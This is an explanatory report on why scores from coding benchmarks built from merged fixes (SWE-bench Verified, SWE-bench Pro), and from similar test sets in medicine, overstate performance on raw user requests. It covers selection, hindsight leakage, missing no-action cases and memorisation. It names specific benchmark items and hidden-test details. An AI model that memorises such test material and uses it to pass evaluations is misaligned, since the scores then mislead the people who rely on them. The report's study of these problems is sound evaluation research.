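# Benchmarks built from finished human work, and how well their scores hold on raw inputs

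## What goes into a benchmark, and what reaches an agent at work?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Writing good tasks from scratch is slow, so many builders start from work that people have already completed, such as bugs that programmers have fixed, disputes that courts have decided, and illnesses that doctors have diagnosed and written up. An agent is an AI model that takes several steps with tools such as file search or code execution. When people use an agent at work, it gets what exists before the work is done, which may be a vague request, an unsorted folder, or a complaint that calls for no action. Researchers in software, law, medicine and science have begun to measure whether scores on tasks built from finished work carry over to these raw inputs.

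### One ticket, told twice

A user of pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, opened a ticket titled *Use Python type hints for UML generation* on GitHub, a website that hosts code and bug reports. The user complained that pyreverse, the pylint component that draws diagrams of a program's structure, seemed to ignore type hints, the labels that declare what kind of value a variable holds. The ticket included three lines of code and a screenshot of the diagram, and asked for "something like" the label "String" in the output, although Python's own name for that type is "str". Somebody in the thread asked whether the feature was in the pipeline, and a maintainer replied that the project had no pipeline as such, only milestones. Those responsible for pylint still had to decide whether this was a bug or a feature request, and whether it was worth anybody's time.

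Eventually a contributor wrote a fix, the maintainers accepted it, and the ticket became item pylint-4551 of SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard test of coding agents. The item appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent gets the opening text of the ticket and a copy of pylint's code from just before the fix, but not the thread that followed. The screenshot is included only as a web address, which agents can't open in test runs like those behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page, where they have no network access. After the agent edits the code, a script runs tests that the agent has never seen, including those the contributor wrote for the fix.

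This ticket was orderly by the standards of a busy project. In sympy, a Python library for algebra, one fix closed three tickets about the same function, and the benchmark item quotes only the last. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports, and also mentions stale reports about faults that somebody has already fixed. The right response to a stale report is to leave the code alone, so it is an example of a no-action case, an input for which the agent should do nothing, decline, ask, or pass the matter on.

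People who type straight into a coding agent tend to supply less information than people who file tickets. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and agents with 1,229 benchmark texts, using an AI model to label the contents of each. They found that 88% of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem and at most some incidental context, such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark texts. The tone was casual in 87% of the real requests and formal in 94% of the benchmark texts. Length differed less, with real requests averaging 1,427 characters, against 1,672 to 2,776 in the coding benchmarks that the team measured. However, a few long pastes can raise the average even when many requests are only one line, and the missing content matters more than the length.

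In this report, a *finished artifact* is the end product of human work, such as a merged fix, a judgment, a paper or a published case report. *Raw input* is the material as it stood before anyone sorted it, selected from it or wrote it up. *Curation* is the selecting, ordering, cleaning and rewording that turns raw inputs into a finished artifact or a test item. The *answer key* is whatever a benchmark grades against. For pylint-4551 it is a set of hidden tests, and elsewhere it is a recorded verdict, a final diagnosis, or a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain.

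### From 93,139 code changes to 500 tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench by starting from fixes and working back to the requests that prompted them. They considered GitHub a rich but "noisy, ad-hoc" source, so they designed a series of filters. They chose 12 projects from the most downloaded Python packages, because popular projects tend to be better maintained and have clearer rules for contributors and more tests. They then collected the projects' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers can merge (accept) or reject.

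Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if it had been merged, named a ticket that it resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and edited at least one test file. They then ran the tests before and after applying the fix, and kept only items where at least one test went from failing to passing. They dropped items that would not install or run. They also tried to drop items whose tests called a function that the fix had introduced, since no one could guess its name from the ticket, but they evidently missed pylint-4551.

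The result was 2,294 tasks. OpenAI suspected that some of them were close to impossible, and recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen a random 1,699 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the ticket was too vague to be fair, and again on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague tickets and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3%. From the remainder, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and drew the others at random.

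| Step | What an item needed to stay | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A pull request in one of 12 Python projects | – | 93,139 |
| Filter on attributes | Merged, linked to a ticket, edits test files | 81,732 | 11,407 |
| Filter by running the code | Installs; a test goes from fail to pass | 9,113 | 2,294 |
| Sample for review | Random draw | 595 | 1,699 |
| Human screening | No severe fault according to any of three developers | about 1,160 | about 539 |
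| Final selection | Longer tasks first, the rest at random | about 39 | 500 |

About one pull request in 186 survived. That ratio understates the selection because the count starts with pull requests. Tickets that maintainers closed because they could not reproduce the fault or did not want the feature seldom have a merged fix, so they are missing from the top row too.

OpenAI screened the tasks because it thought the original benchmark underestimated what models could do. A task that nobody could solve from the information supplied is a poor test of a model. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the screened one. Some of that rise came from a shift towards shorter tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI conceded that its filter was probably too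 strict.

The remaining tasks were mostly small bug fixes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers judged 39% of the tasks to be trivial changes taking under 15 minutes and another 52% to need less than an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and nearly half of all tasks come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain attribute the small size of the tasks to the filters, because a merged change that also touches the tests is likely to be a small, isolated repair, and human screening then removes tickets that a programmer might have resolved with more context. They still consider the set-up realistic because the model receives what a maintainer would see. This is true of the code and the ticket text, but a maintainer also sees the comments and neighbouring tickets. Jimenez and colleagues stored early comments in a separate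 field but did not use them in their own experiments.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Benchmarks are still built the same way. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) began with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, or about one task for every 920 pull requests. Some of the loss came from installation failures rather than a preference for tidy material, since the software agent had one attempt at installing each project and succeeded with only about a fifth of them. A check on the clarity of the ticket text removed another 8,300 candidates.

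### Recall, precision and prevalence

For that last check, Badertdinov and colleagues used AI judges instead of human readers, and they tested candidate judges on the 1,699 tickets that OpenAI's developers had rated. Their results illustrate three measures used in every field where someone has to pick the relevant, or positive, items out of a collection. *Precision* is the share of the items a system flags that are truly positive. *Recall* is the share of all positive items that the system finds. *Prevalence* is the share of the whole collection that is positive. Lawyers in e-discovery, who search large document collections for evidence in lawsuits, call it richness.

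Here a "positive" is a ticket that the developers considered underspecified, and 38.3% of the tickets were positive (the prevalence). One judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.24. Those rates imply roughly these counts.

| | Underspecified, according to developers | Clear, according to developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 156 | 52 | 208 |
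| Judge let it through | 495 | 996 | 1,491 |
| Total | 651 | 1,048 | 1,699 |

The judge's flags were usually right (precision was 156 out of 208), but it missed about three out of four underspecified tickets (recall was 156 out of 651). Overall accuracy doesn't show how many it missed. The judge agreed with the developers on 68% of the tickets, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 62%.

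Precision also depends on prevalence, even if the system stays the same. Suppose that only 5% of tickets were underspecified, and that the judge still caught 24% of those and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 tickets, it would catch 12 of the 50 underspecified ones and wrongly flag about 47 of the 950 clear ones. Its precision would drop from 75% to about 20%. Precision measured on a collection where positives are common cannot be assumed to hold where they are rare. In SWE-bench, every ticket needs a code change because of how the benchmark was built.

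### Why builders start from finished work

A merged fix is public, it comes with an answer that the maintainers accepted, and a computer can grade any number of new attempts against it. In the SWE-bench documentation, an item is a short record with fields for the ticket text, the version of the code, the tests, and the human solution. The solution field carries the advice "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

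The savings are large. Badertdinov and colleagues put the cost of the AI model that installed their 21,692 projects at roughly $1,900, although building and testing the tasks took another 26,400 hours of computer time. OpenAI's screening of 1,699 tasks, by contrast, required more than 5,000 separate human assessments. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, suggests in BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that machine-learning researchers prefer large, automatically scored sets because these give them a signal to improve against. Product teams, he suggests, need smaller sets that resemble what their users do, and these are expensive to curate carefully. Automatic grading is reliable only if the tests are thorough, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found tests in SWE-bench too thin to catch some wrong fixes.

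Other professions leave behind finished artifacts with the same attractions.

| Finished artifact | What preceded it | Who did the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Merged fix and its ticket | Complaints, duplicates, screenshots, discussion, abandoned attempts | The reporter, maintainers and reviewers |
| Court judgment | Client interviews, correspondence, witness statements, exhibits, competing arguments | The parties' lawyers, then the judge |
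| Research paper | Notebooks, raw data, failed runs, hypotheses that led nowhere | The authors, then referees and editors |
| Published case report | The patient's own account, clinical notes, irrelevant test results, mistaken first diagnoses | The treating doctors, then the authors and editors |

In each row, the people who did the sorting knew more than the person who first faced the problem, and by the end they usually knew the outcome.

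### Degrees of rawness

"Raw" is a relative term. A doctor's note is rawer than a published case report, because nobody has yet cut the irrelevant results or arranged the story to lead to the diagnosis. But the note already includes the answers to the doctor's questions. A patient who complains of tiredness may mention a tick bite only because the doctor thought to ask about walks in the woods. Anyone who reads the note learns about the bite without having to think of that question.

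Tickets, too, are organised before benchmark builders find them. The pylint user had arranged the complaint under headings for current and expected behaviour. Even the requests that Kim and colleagues studied had been cleaned up. The team started with more than 6,000 sessions, kept only the opening message of each, and removed conversation, pasted AI output and anything that did not express a task an agent could act on. The remaining 718 requests have much rawer wording than benchmark texts, but they include few messages from which an agent would have to work out whether there was a task at all.

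A benchmark can also leave the wording of its items raw while selecting them carefully. SWE-bench copies ticket text largely unchanged. One item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, consists of a user's remark that a setting seems to have no effect, two links to the code, and the question "Is there anything I am missing?" The ticket is in the benchmark only because the maintainers decided that something was wrong and merged a change. They settled the details in a discussion that a programmer on the project would have had but that curation removed from the agent's view, including the wording of a warning message that the hidden test requires.

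## Why would a test built from finished work overstate performance?

There are five reasons to expect higher scores on finished work than on raw inputs. One is selection. The scikit-learn user's question, "Is there anything I am missing?", became a test item because the maintainers found a real fault behind it. If the user had only misread the manual, there would have been no fix to merge, and the ticket couldn't have entered the benchmark. The other reasons are that items are worded with hindsight, somebody has already completed some stages of the work, the tests lack cases that need no action, and models later train on the published answers.

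### Only the cases that ended cleanly

Suppose that 1,000 requests reach an agent, and that 200 of them end in a merged fix with tests, so that a benchmark builder can use them. The agent succeeds on 80% of those 200 and on 40% of the other 800. If P stands for a group's share of all cases, then

overall success = P(selected) × success on selected + P(not selected) × success on the rest

= 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

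The benchmark contains only the first group, so it shows 0.80. These numbers are made up, but the identity holds for any others, and rearranging it gives the size of the error:

benchmark score − overall success = P(not selected) × (success on selected − success on the rest).

In this example, the error is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. A random sample of 200 requests would cause little error, because the success rate would be about the same inside and outside the sample. When builders keep one case in 186, as the SWE-bench filters and screening did, P(not selected) is almost 1, so the error is about as large as the difference in success rate between the selected and unselected cases. The benchmark score doesn't measure that difference. If we know only that an agent solves 80% of a selected fifth of cases, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.96.

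One step of the SWE-bench selection allows a comparison between kept and discarded tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept, which implies about 11% on the 1,794 that it left out. The 11% is not a reliable measure of GPT-4o's skill on messy work, because some of the tasks left out had tests that a correct fix could fail. Most of the cases that benchmark builders discard have no score at all. A ticket that never led to a merged fix has no answer key, so somebody would have to decide what counts as success.

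### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers met the same problem long before coding agents existed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later writers named this "spectrum bias". For example, a pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most women at the clinic are either definitely pregnant or accompanying somebody who is, and few are in the very early stages, when a test is most likely to be wrong.

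Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, the test is right for 97% of each group. In the general population, it is right for 72% of infected people and 92% of uninfected people. Suppose a family doctor uses the test on patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. The doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be correct based on the hospital study, but only 50% based on the population study. Both calculations assume the same prevalence, so the difference comes entirely from who took part in the studies.

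Reviewers measure this effect by comparing the *diagnostic odds ratio* across many published studies. This is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive, divided by the odds that a person without it does. A test that is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy has odds of 4 and ¼, so its ratio is 16. In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues examined 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. The odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies that compared known patients with a separate group of controls as in those that tested an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5, roughly the range of values compatible with the data). Tripling the ratio would make the 80% test appear to be right about 87% of the time.

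Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 other studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the result is compatible with no effect. The evidence was firmer for two milder shortcomings. Odds ratios were 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1) in studies that did not take patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2) in those that collected their data retrospectively. Both practices resemble what a benchmark builder does when choosing among records after the event. Either would add about three points to the 80% test.

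The effect varies widely around these averages. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a 2021 review, cites a meta-analysis in which magnetic resonance imaging appeared 14 times as accurate at detecting ruptured breast implants in studies that included patients with symptoms. By contrast, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) found that accuracy hardly changed after the reviewers dropped the four studies that had enrolled people not suspected of having the disease. The medical evidence gives good reason to expect that clear-cut cases will inflate a test's measured accuracy, but it is little help in predicting by how much.

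### Text written by people who knew the answer

Hindsight affects how the remaining cases are worded. Someone who knows how a case ended tends to keep the details that led to the answer, leave out those that led nowhere, and describe the problem in the vocabulary of its solution. For example, a published report on a tired patient with Lyme disease might mention the tick bite in its second sentence. Such wording can cause *leakage*, which is information in a test input that would not have been available when the real task had to be done. Court judgments carry the same risk, because the judge who sets out the facts has already decided who wins.

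The tickets in SWE-bench are less exposed to leakage, since most users write them before anybody has found the fix. But details of the fix can still leak in later, when benchmark builders try to make vague tickets fair. According to *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), several newer coding benchmarks add hints taken from the finished fix, so that an agent doesn't have to guess the names that the hidden tests use. One of these benchmarks is SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks. One of its tasks is to add a way to detect a machine's language settings to Ansible, a program for setting up computers automatically. A sparse hint gives the new function's name, file and arguments. A fuller hint, which an AI model wrote after seeing the fix, is thirteen times as long. It also includes the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, so the agent has less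 to work out itself.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* suggests that the kind of hint matters more than the number of names in it. On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the model GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 when the hints covered only names that appear in both the fix and the tests, an average of 1.2 per task. With broader selections, averaging between 4.8 and 17.2 names per task, it solved 92 to 95. Each setting had a single run, so a difference of one to four tasks could easily be chance. Descriptions of what the new code should do and how it should work raised the *resolve rate*, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes the tests, but they did this by disclosing parts of the solution.

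### Stages that somebody else has completed

By the time the pylint ticket existed, a user had noticed that type hints were missing from a diagram, traced the omission to pyreverse, and written down what the output should look like. An agent that starts from a pile of diagrams and a complaint that "the docs are off" would have to do all of this itself. If we divide the work into noticing a problem, finding the material that bears on it, framing it as a task and solving it, success on the whole is a product:

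notice 0.90 × find 0.80 × frame 0.85 × solve 0.80 = 0.49.

A benchmark that supplies the results of the first three stages measures only the last, on which the agent scores 0.80. An agent that must complete all four stages itself fails on about half of the cases, even though none of the four rates looks alarming on its own.

Multiplying the rates gives the exact overall success rate if each rate covers only cases that passed the earlier stages. Researchers are more likely to test each stage separately on the same set of cases, and then the product is right only if failures at one stage are independent of failures at the others. They probably aren't, because a confusing request is hard to find material for, hard to frame and hard to solve. Overall success could be as high as 0.80, the lowest of the four rates, if the failures overlapped as much as possible, or as low as 0.35 if they never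 overlapped, since the failure rates add up to 0.65. Only a test of the complete task can show where in that range an agent falls.

The product is also accurate only if agents never recover from an early mistake. In practice, an agent can notice halfway through a repair that it is in the wrong file. If the agent in the example recovered from half of its failures to find the right material, "find" would rise to 0.90 and the product to 0.55. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe such a recovery in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They gave an agent the same Django bug twice, once in the original code and once in a copy where invented names replaced familiar file and class names. In the original, the agent searched for a well-known Django term, went almost straight to the faulty file, and finished in 37 actions. In the copy, it listed directories, read neighbouring code and built a small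 reproduction of the bug, reaching the same fix after 217 actions. The limit was 250 actions per task, and with a limit of 200 the recovery would have counted as a failure.

### Requests that call for no action

Every SWE-bench item requires a change to the code, so an agent that always changes something loses no points for it. At work, the same agent would respond to an outdated bug report by editing code that already works, and a colleague would have to read the edit and reject it. Suppose a quarter of incoming requests need no change, and an agent with a benchmark score of 0.80 edits the code every time. It handles 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, of the requests correctly. The shortfall grows with the share of requests that need no change, and that share can't be recovered from a collection of merged fixes.

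A benchmark that includes no-action cases can still overstate performance. In τ-bench, an agent uses tools to handle customers' requests. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an empty response also counted as a success on these tasks. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one running on GPT-4o passed 35%. A sound no-action case has to distinguish an agent that checked the rules and refused from one that did nothing.

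### Answers that models have already seen

Finished work is usually public, and AI developers train their models on public text and code. A model may therefore have seen the fix for a SWE-bench ticket many times before anyone tests it on that ticket, but it can't have seen the fix for a newly reported bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs of memorization by withholding information that models would need to work out the answer. In the first experiment, ten models received only a project's name and the text of a ticket, and had to name a file that the fix had changed. In the second, the team deleted the functions that the fix had modified and asked the models to write them again from the ticket and the rest of the file. They then measured how many of the five-token sequences in the output also appeared in the real fixed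 version (a token is a word or part of one). Any model that knows Python well should have some success at both tasks, so the team compared results on SWE-bench Verified with results on other sets of tasks. The table gives the results for the strongest model in each experiment.

| Source of the tasks | o3 names a correct file | The same, without tickets that mention a path | Claude 4 Opus, overlap with the fixed function |
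|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample of 200) | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer tickets from SWE-bench projects (217) | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects (245) | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

(The paper's abstract puts the best file-naming result on outside projects at 53%, but its chart has o3 at 55% and Claude 4 Opus at 56%.)

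The seven outside projects include numpy and pandas, which are at least as familiar to Python programmers as most of the SWE-bench projects. If general knowledge of popular code explained the results, models should do about as well on them. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual items and also do better on the benchmark's projects in general. The table better supports the conclusion about memorised items. o3's score falls 21 points from the top row to the bottom, and 17 of those points are lost on other tickets from the same projects, most of them newer than the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's developers also screened SWE-bench Verified for clear tickets, which make it easier to guess the file. That could account for some of the seven points between the first two rows, but hardly for the whole decline.

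A third experiment gave models the lines of code just before each change and asked them to continue the code. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified items. Some of these passages may be only a line or so long, and a good programmer will occasionally write the same line by chance. The experiment did not include a comparison with other benchmarks, so the share due to memory is unknown.

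OpenAI has more direct evidence of memorisation on particular items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that is not requested in the ticket, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the ticket for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than an item's identification number. GPT-5 could see the fix while asking, which could have contaminated the answers, so another model checked the strongest examples for clues that GPT-5 had revealed. The exercise shows that memorisation happens, but OpenAI gives no figure for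 how many points it adds to scores.

Chen and colleagues altered SWE-bench Verified in four ways without changing the program's behaviour or the bug. They reworded the tickets, renamed the project's files and functions, shuffled the order of definitions, and rewrote the code around the fault. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, by 14.4 points, but the team ran it only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of memorisation. Rewording the tickets made almost no difference. Renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own.

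Odd names might also lower scores simply by making code harder to read. Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would be fewer than five tasks, which a sample of this size can't reliably detect. The result therefore makes memory the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out the effect of harder-to-read code.

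More than 80% of the additional actions in the disguised projects went into finding the right place, the "find" stage of the product above, rather than editing or testing. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which already explored a lot, went from 46 actions per task to 100 and lost 6 points. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 actions to 20 and lost 11 points. Some of this familiarity is a legitimate advantage, since an agent that works on Django every day benefits from knowing where things are in Django. That benefit disappears when a company uses the same agent on private code, which is where a SWE-bench score will mislead the most.

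### Why the score could be too low instead

Finished work can also produce a test that is harder than the job. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, attributes many faults in SWE-bench Pro to the long GitHub discussions around a fix, which produce tickets, code and tests that do not always match. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests too lax to catch incomplete work, which raises scores. Others have tests that reject correct work because they require details no one could infer from the task.

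Errors that raise a benchmark's scores and errors that lower them can hide each other. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. For example, GPT-5.2 made up for missing context by remembering the "edit_only" parameter. The resulting score may look plausible but would be a poor guide to how the model does on a new ticket with a colleague to ask.

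Selection can also remove easy cases. Rutjes and colleagues note that researchers who leave out clear-cut patients, because confirming the diagnosis would be costly or invasive, will underestimate a test's accuracy. In their data, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had odds ratios half as high as studies that chose patients by symptoms (0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9). They speculate that doctors treat the obvious cases without the test and never order it for the unlikely ones, which leaves only the doubtful cases. Something similar probably happens in software. A maintainer who spots a misspelt variable will often correct it without opening a ticket, and the SWE-bench filters then discard the change because it has no linked ticket. The agent would then succeed more often on the discarded cases than on the selected ones, and the benchmark would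 understate its performance.

An agent at work can also ask questions. It could have asked the pylint user whether "str" was acceptable in place of "String", but in SWE-bench there is nobody to answer. Having a user present helps only if the agent notices that it lacks something and asks instead of guessing. Researchers have begun to test for this. Ambig-SWE, which *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* mentions among related work, measures whether agents detect that a request is incomplete and obtain the missing details.

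## How do coding agents fare on real user requests?

Most real requests to coding agents contain little beyond a statement of the problem. To test how this affects performance, Kim and colleagues gave seven models the same tasks twice, once with the original benchmark text and once with a request shortened and reworded to resemble what developers type. In this paired comparison, only the form of the request changed, while the code, the accepted fix and the hidden tests stayed the same. The resolve rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points with the reworded requests.

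### Where the requests come from

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from developers who installed Entire, a tool that records coding sessions and links them to the resulting code changes. The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. Kim's team used an earlier, smaller release. Everyone in the logs chose to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

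Only a minority of these developers' requests are for writing or repairing code. Of the 229,000 prompts, 18.2% are questions about existing code, 12.6% concern routine version control, 12.1% are requests for new code and another 12.1% are for debugging. Nearly a third fit no category. Kim and colleagues kept only the requests for new code or debugging, because those resemble benchmark tasks. Even a realistic rewording of SWE-bench therefore covers only about a quarter of what people ask for.

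### The same tasks with thinner requests

The team used GPT-5.4 to sort each bug report into five kinds of information: the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the fault, the environment (such as software versions), and anything else. Feature requests have three kinds: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else. GPT-5.4 then reworded each part as a casual instruction, leaving code and error messages unchanged. The team kept only reports and requests that had every kind of information for their type, so that it could remove any of them. This left 381 task families, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for features. All versions within a family describe the same task and use the same tests.

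For the main comparison, the team drew one short request from each family. About three quarters of these stated only the problem, and the rest added incidental context, in line with the logs. Each model attempted every task three times in each condition, using the same simple agent program with a limit of 100 steps.

| Model | Original text | Realistic request | Change in points | Bug fixes only | Features only |
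|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

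Each model's score fell by between 10% and 16% of its original value. The average drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for features (3.7 points).

The ranking also changed, but only in the middle. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. These models were already within a point of each other, and MiMo's new half-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 ranked in the same order relative to each other in both columns.

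### Which details matter

Kim and colleagues then removed the kinds of information one at a time and ran four of the models on each version. In one of the bug reports, Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, rejected a user's glossary entry for "mysql" as a duplicate of "MySQL". The table shows the versions of that bug report, with the four models' average resolve rate across all 192 bug fixes.

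| Version of the request | The Sphinx ticket | Average resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The user's bug report as written | 56.3% |
| Reworded, nothing removed | The same content as a casual instruction | 56.2% |
| No additional context | Loses a remark about when the error began | 54.5% |
| No environment either | Loses the software versions | 55.2% |
| No reproduction steps either | Loses the commands that trigger the error | 54.4% |
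| Only the problem | Loses the point that "MySQL" and "mysql" are different terms | 46.4% |

The last version reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning message. An agent could satisfy that by accepting both entries as separate terms or by quietly merging them. The line about desired behaviour makes clear what the fix should do. Removing such lines lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, a statistically significant drop for all four models. Removing the other three kinds of information lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and the casual rewording did not lower them. Developers state the desired behaviour in only 5.4% of real bug requests, compared with 73.5% of benchmark bug reports.

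For feature requests, the motivation was the most useful addition, but the evidence is weaker. Removing it lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 7.1 points and the other three models' scores by 1.8 to 2.8 points, which could be chance. A feature request already describes the behaviour the user wants, so removing the motivation loses less information.

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) left the original requests unaltered in *SWE-RPG* and also found that unstated requirements are a major obstacle. They took 163 tasks from Python and Java projects and listed the requirements each request left unstated, an average of 4.5 per task. For example, one user complained that the data-cleaning program OpenRefine stripped spaces from tab-separated files, but did not mention that comma-separated files should keep working as before. Agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Failure to recover an unstated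 requirement was the main bottleneck and accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the set-up. However, the team derived these requirements partly from the accepted fixes, so some may be choices that another maintainer would have made differently.

### Is 6.4 points too much or too little?

The hidden tests probably exaggerate the fall in scores. They were written for a fix to the full ticket, so an agent can fail them by making a sensible choice about something the short request leaves open, even though the developer who typed that request might have been happy with the result.

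Other features of the design make the measured drop in scores too small. The short requests are unusually good because GPT-5.4 extracted them from tickets written by people who had already investigated the problem. For example, "caused by different casing" is a diagnosis, whereas a developer in a hurry might write only that the documentation won't build. Tasks from SWE-bench Pro also come with a list of requirements, which the team merged into the ticket before sorting it. In a feature request, much of that list presumably counts as a description of the feature, so it stays in even the shortest version. Agents also kept any separate file of details such as function names. And since the tasks are public, a model may remember the fix and use it to fill in missing details.

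Kim's team did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Among the seven it did test, better models were affected just as much, and the top scorer lost as many points as any other. This gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in the strongest models, but it is weak evidence about models that explore a project much more thoroughly.

The experiment also uses only the first message of each conversation. In the logs, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts, so they often follow a poor opening request with more messages.

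### When the agent can ask

Coding agents rarely stop to ask users for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code did so in only about 3% of turns. Three benchmarks test what happens when a simulated user can supply the missing information.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten all 500 tickets in SWE-bench Verified, removing most code snippets and error messages. They tested agents under three conditions: with the full ticket, with the short ticket, and with the short ticket plus instructions that required the agent to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user, who knew the full ticket and which files needed changing. Every model did significantly better with the user than with the short ticket alone, by as much as 74% in relative terms. With the user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-ticket score, and the weakest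 model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54% of its own.

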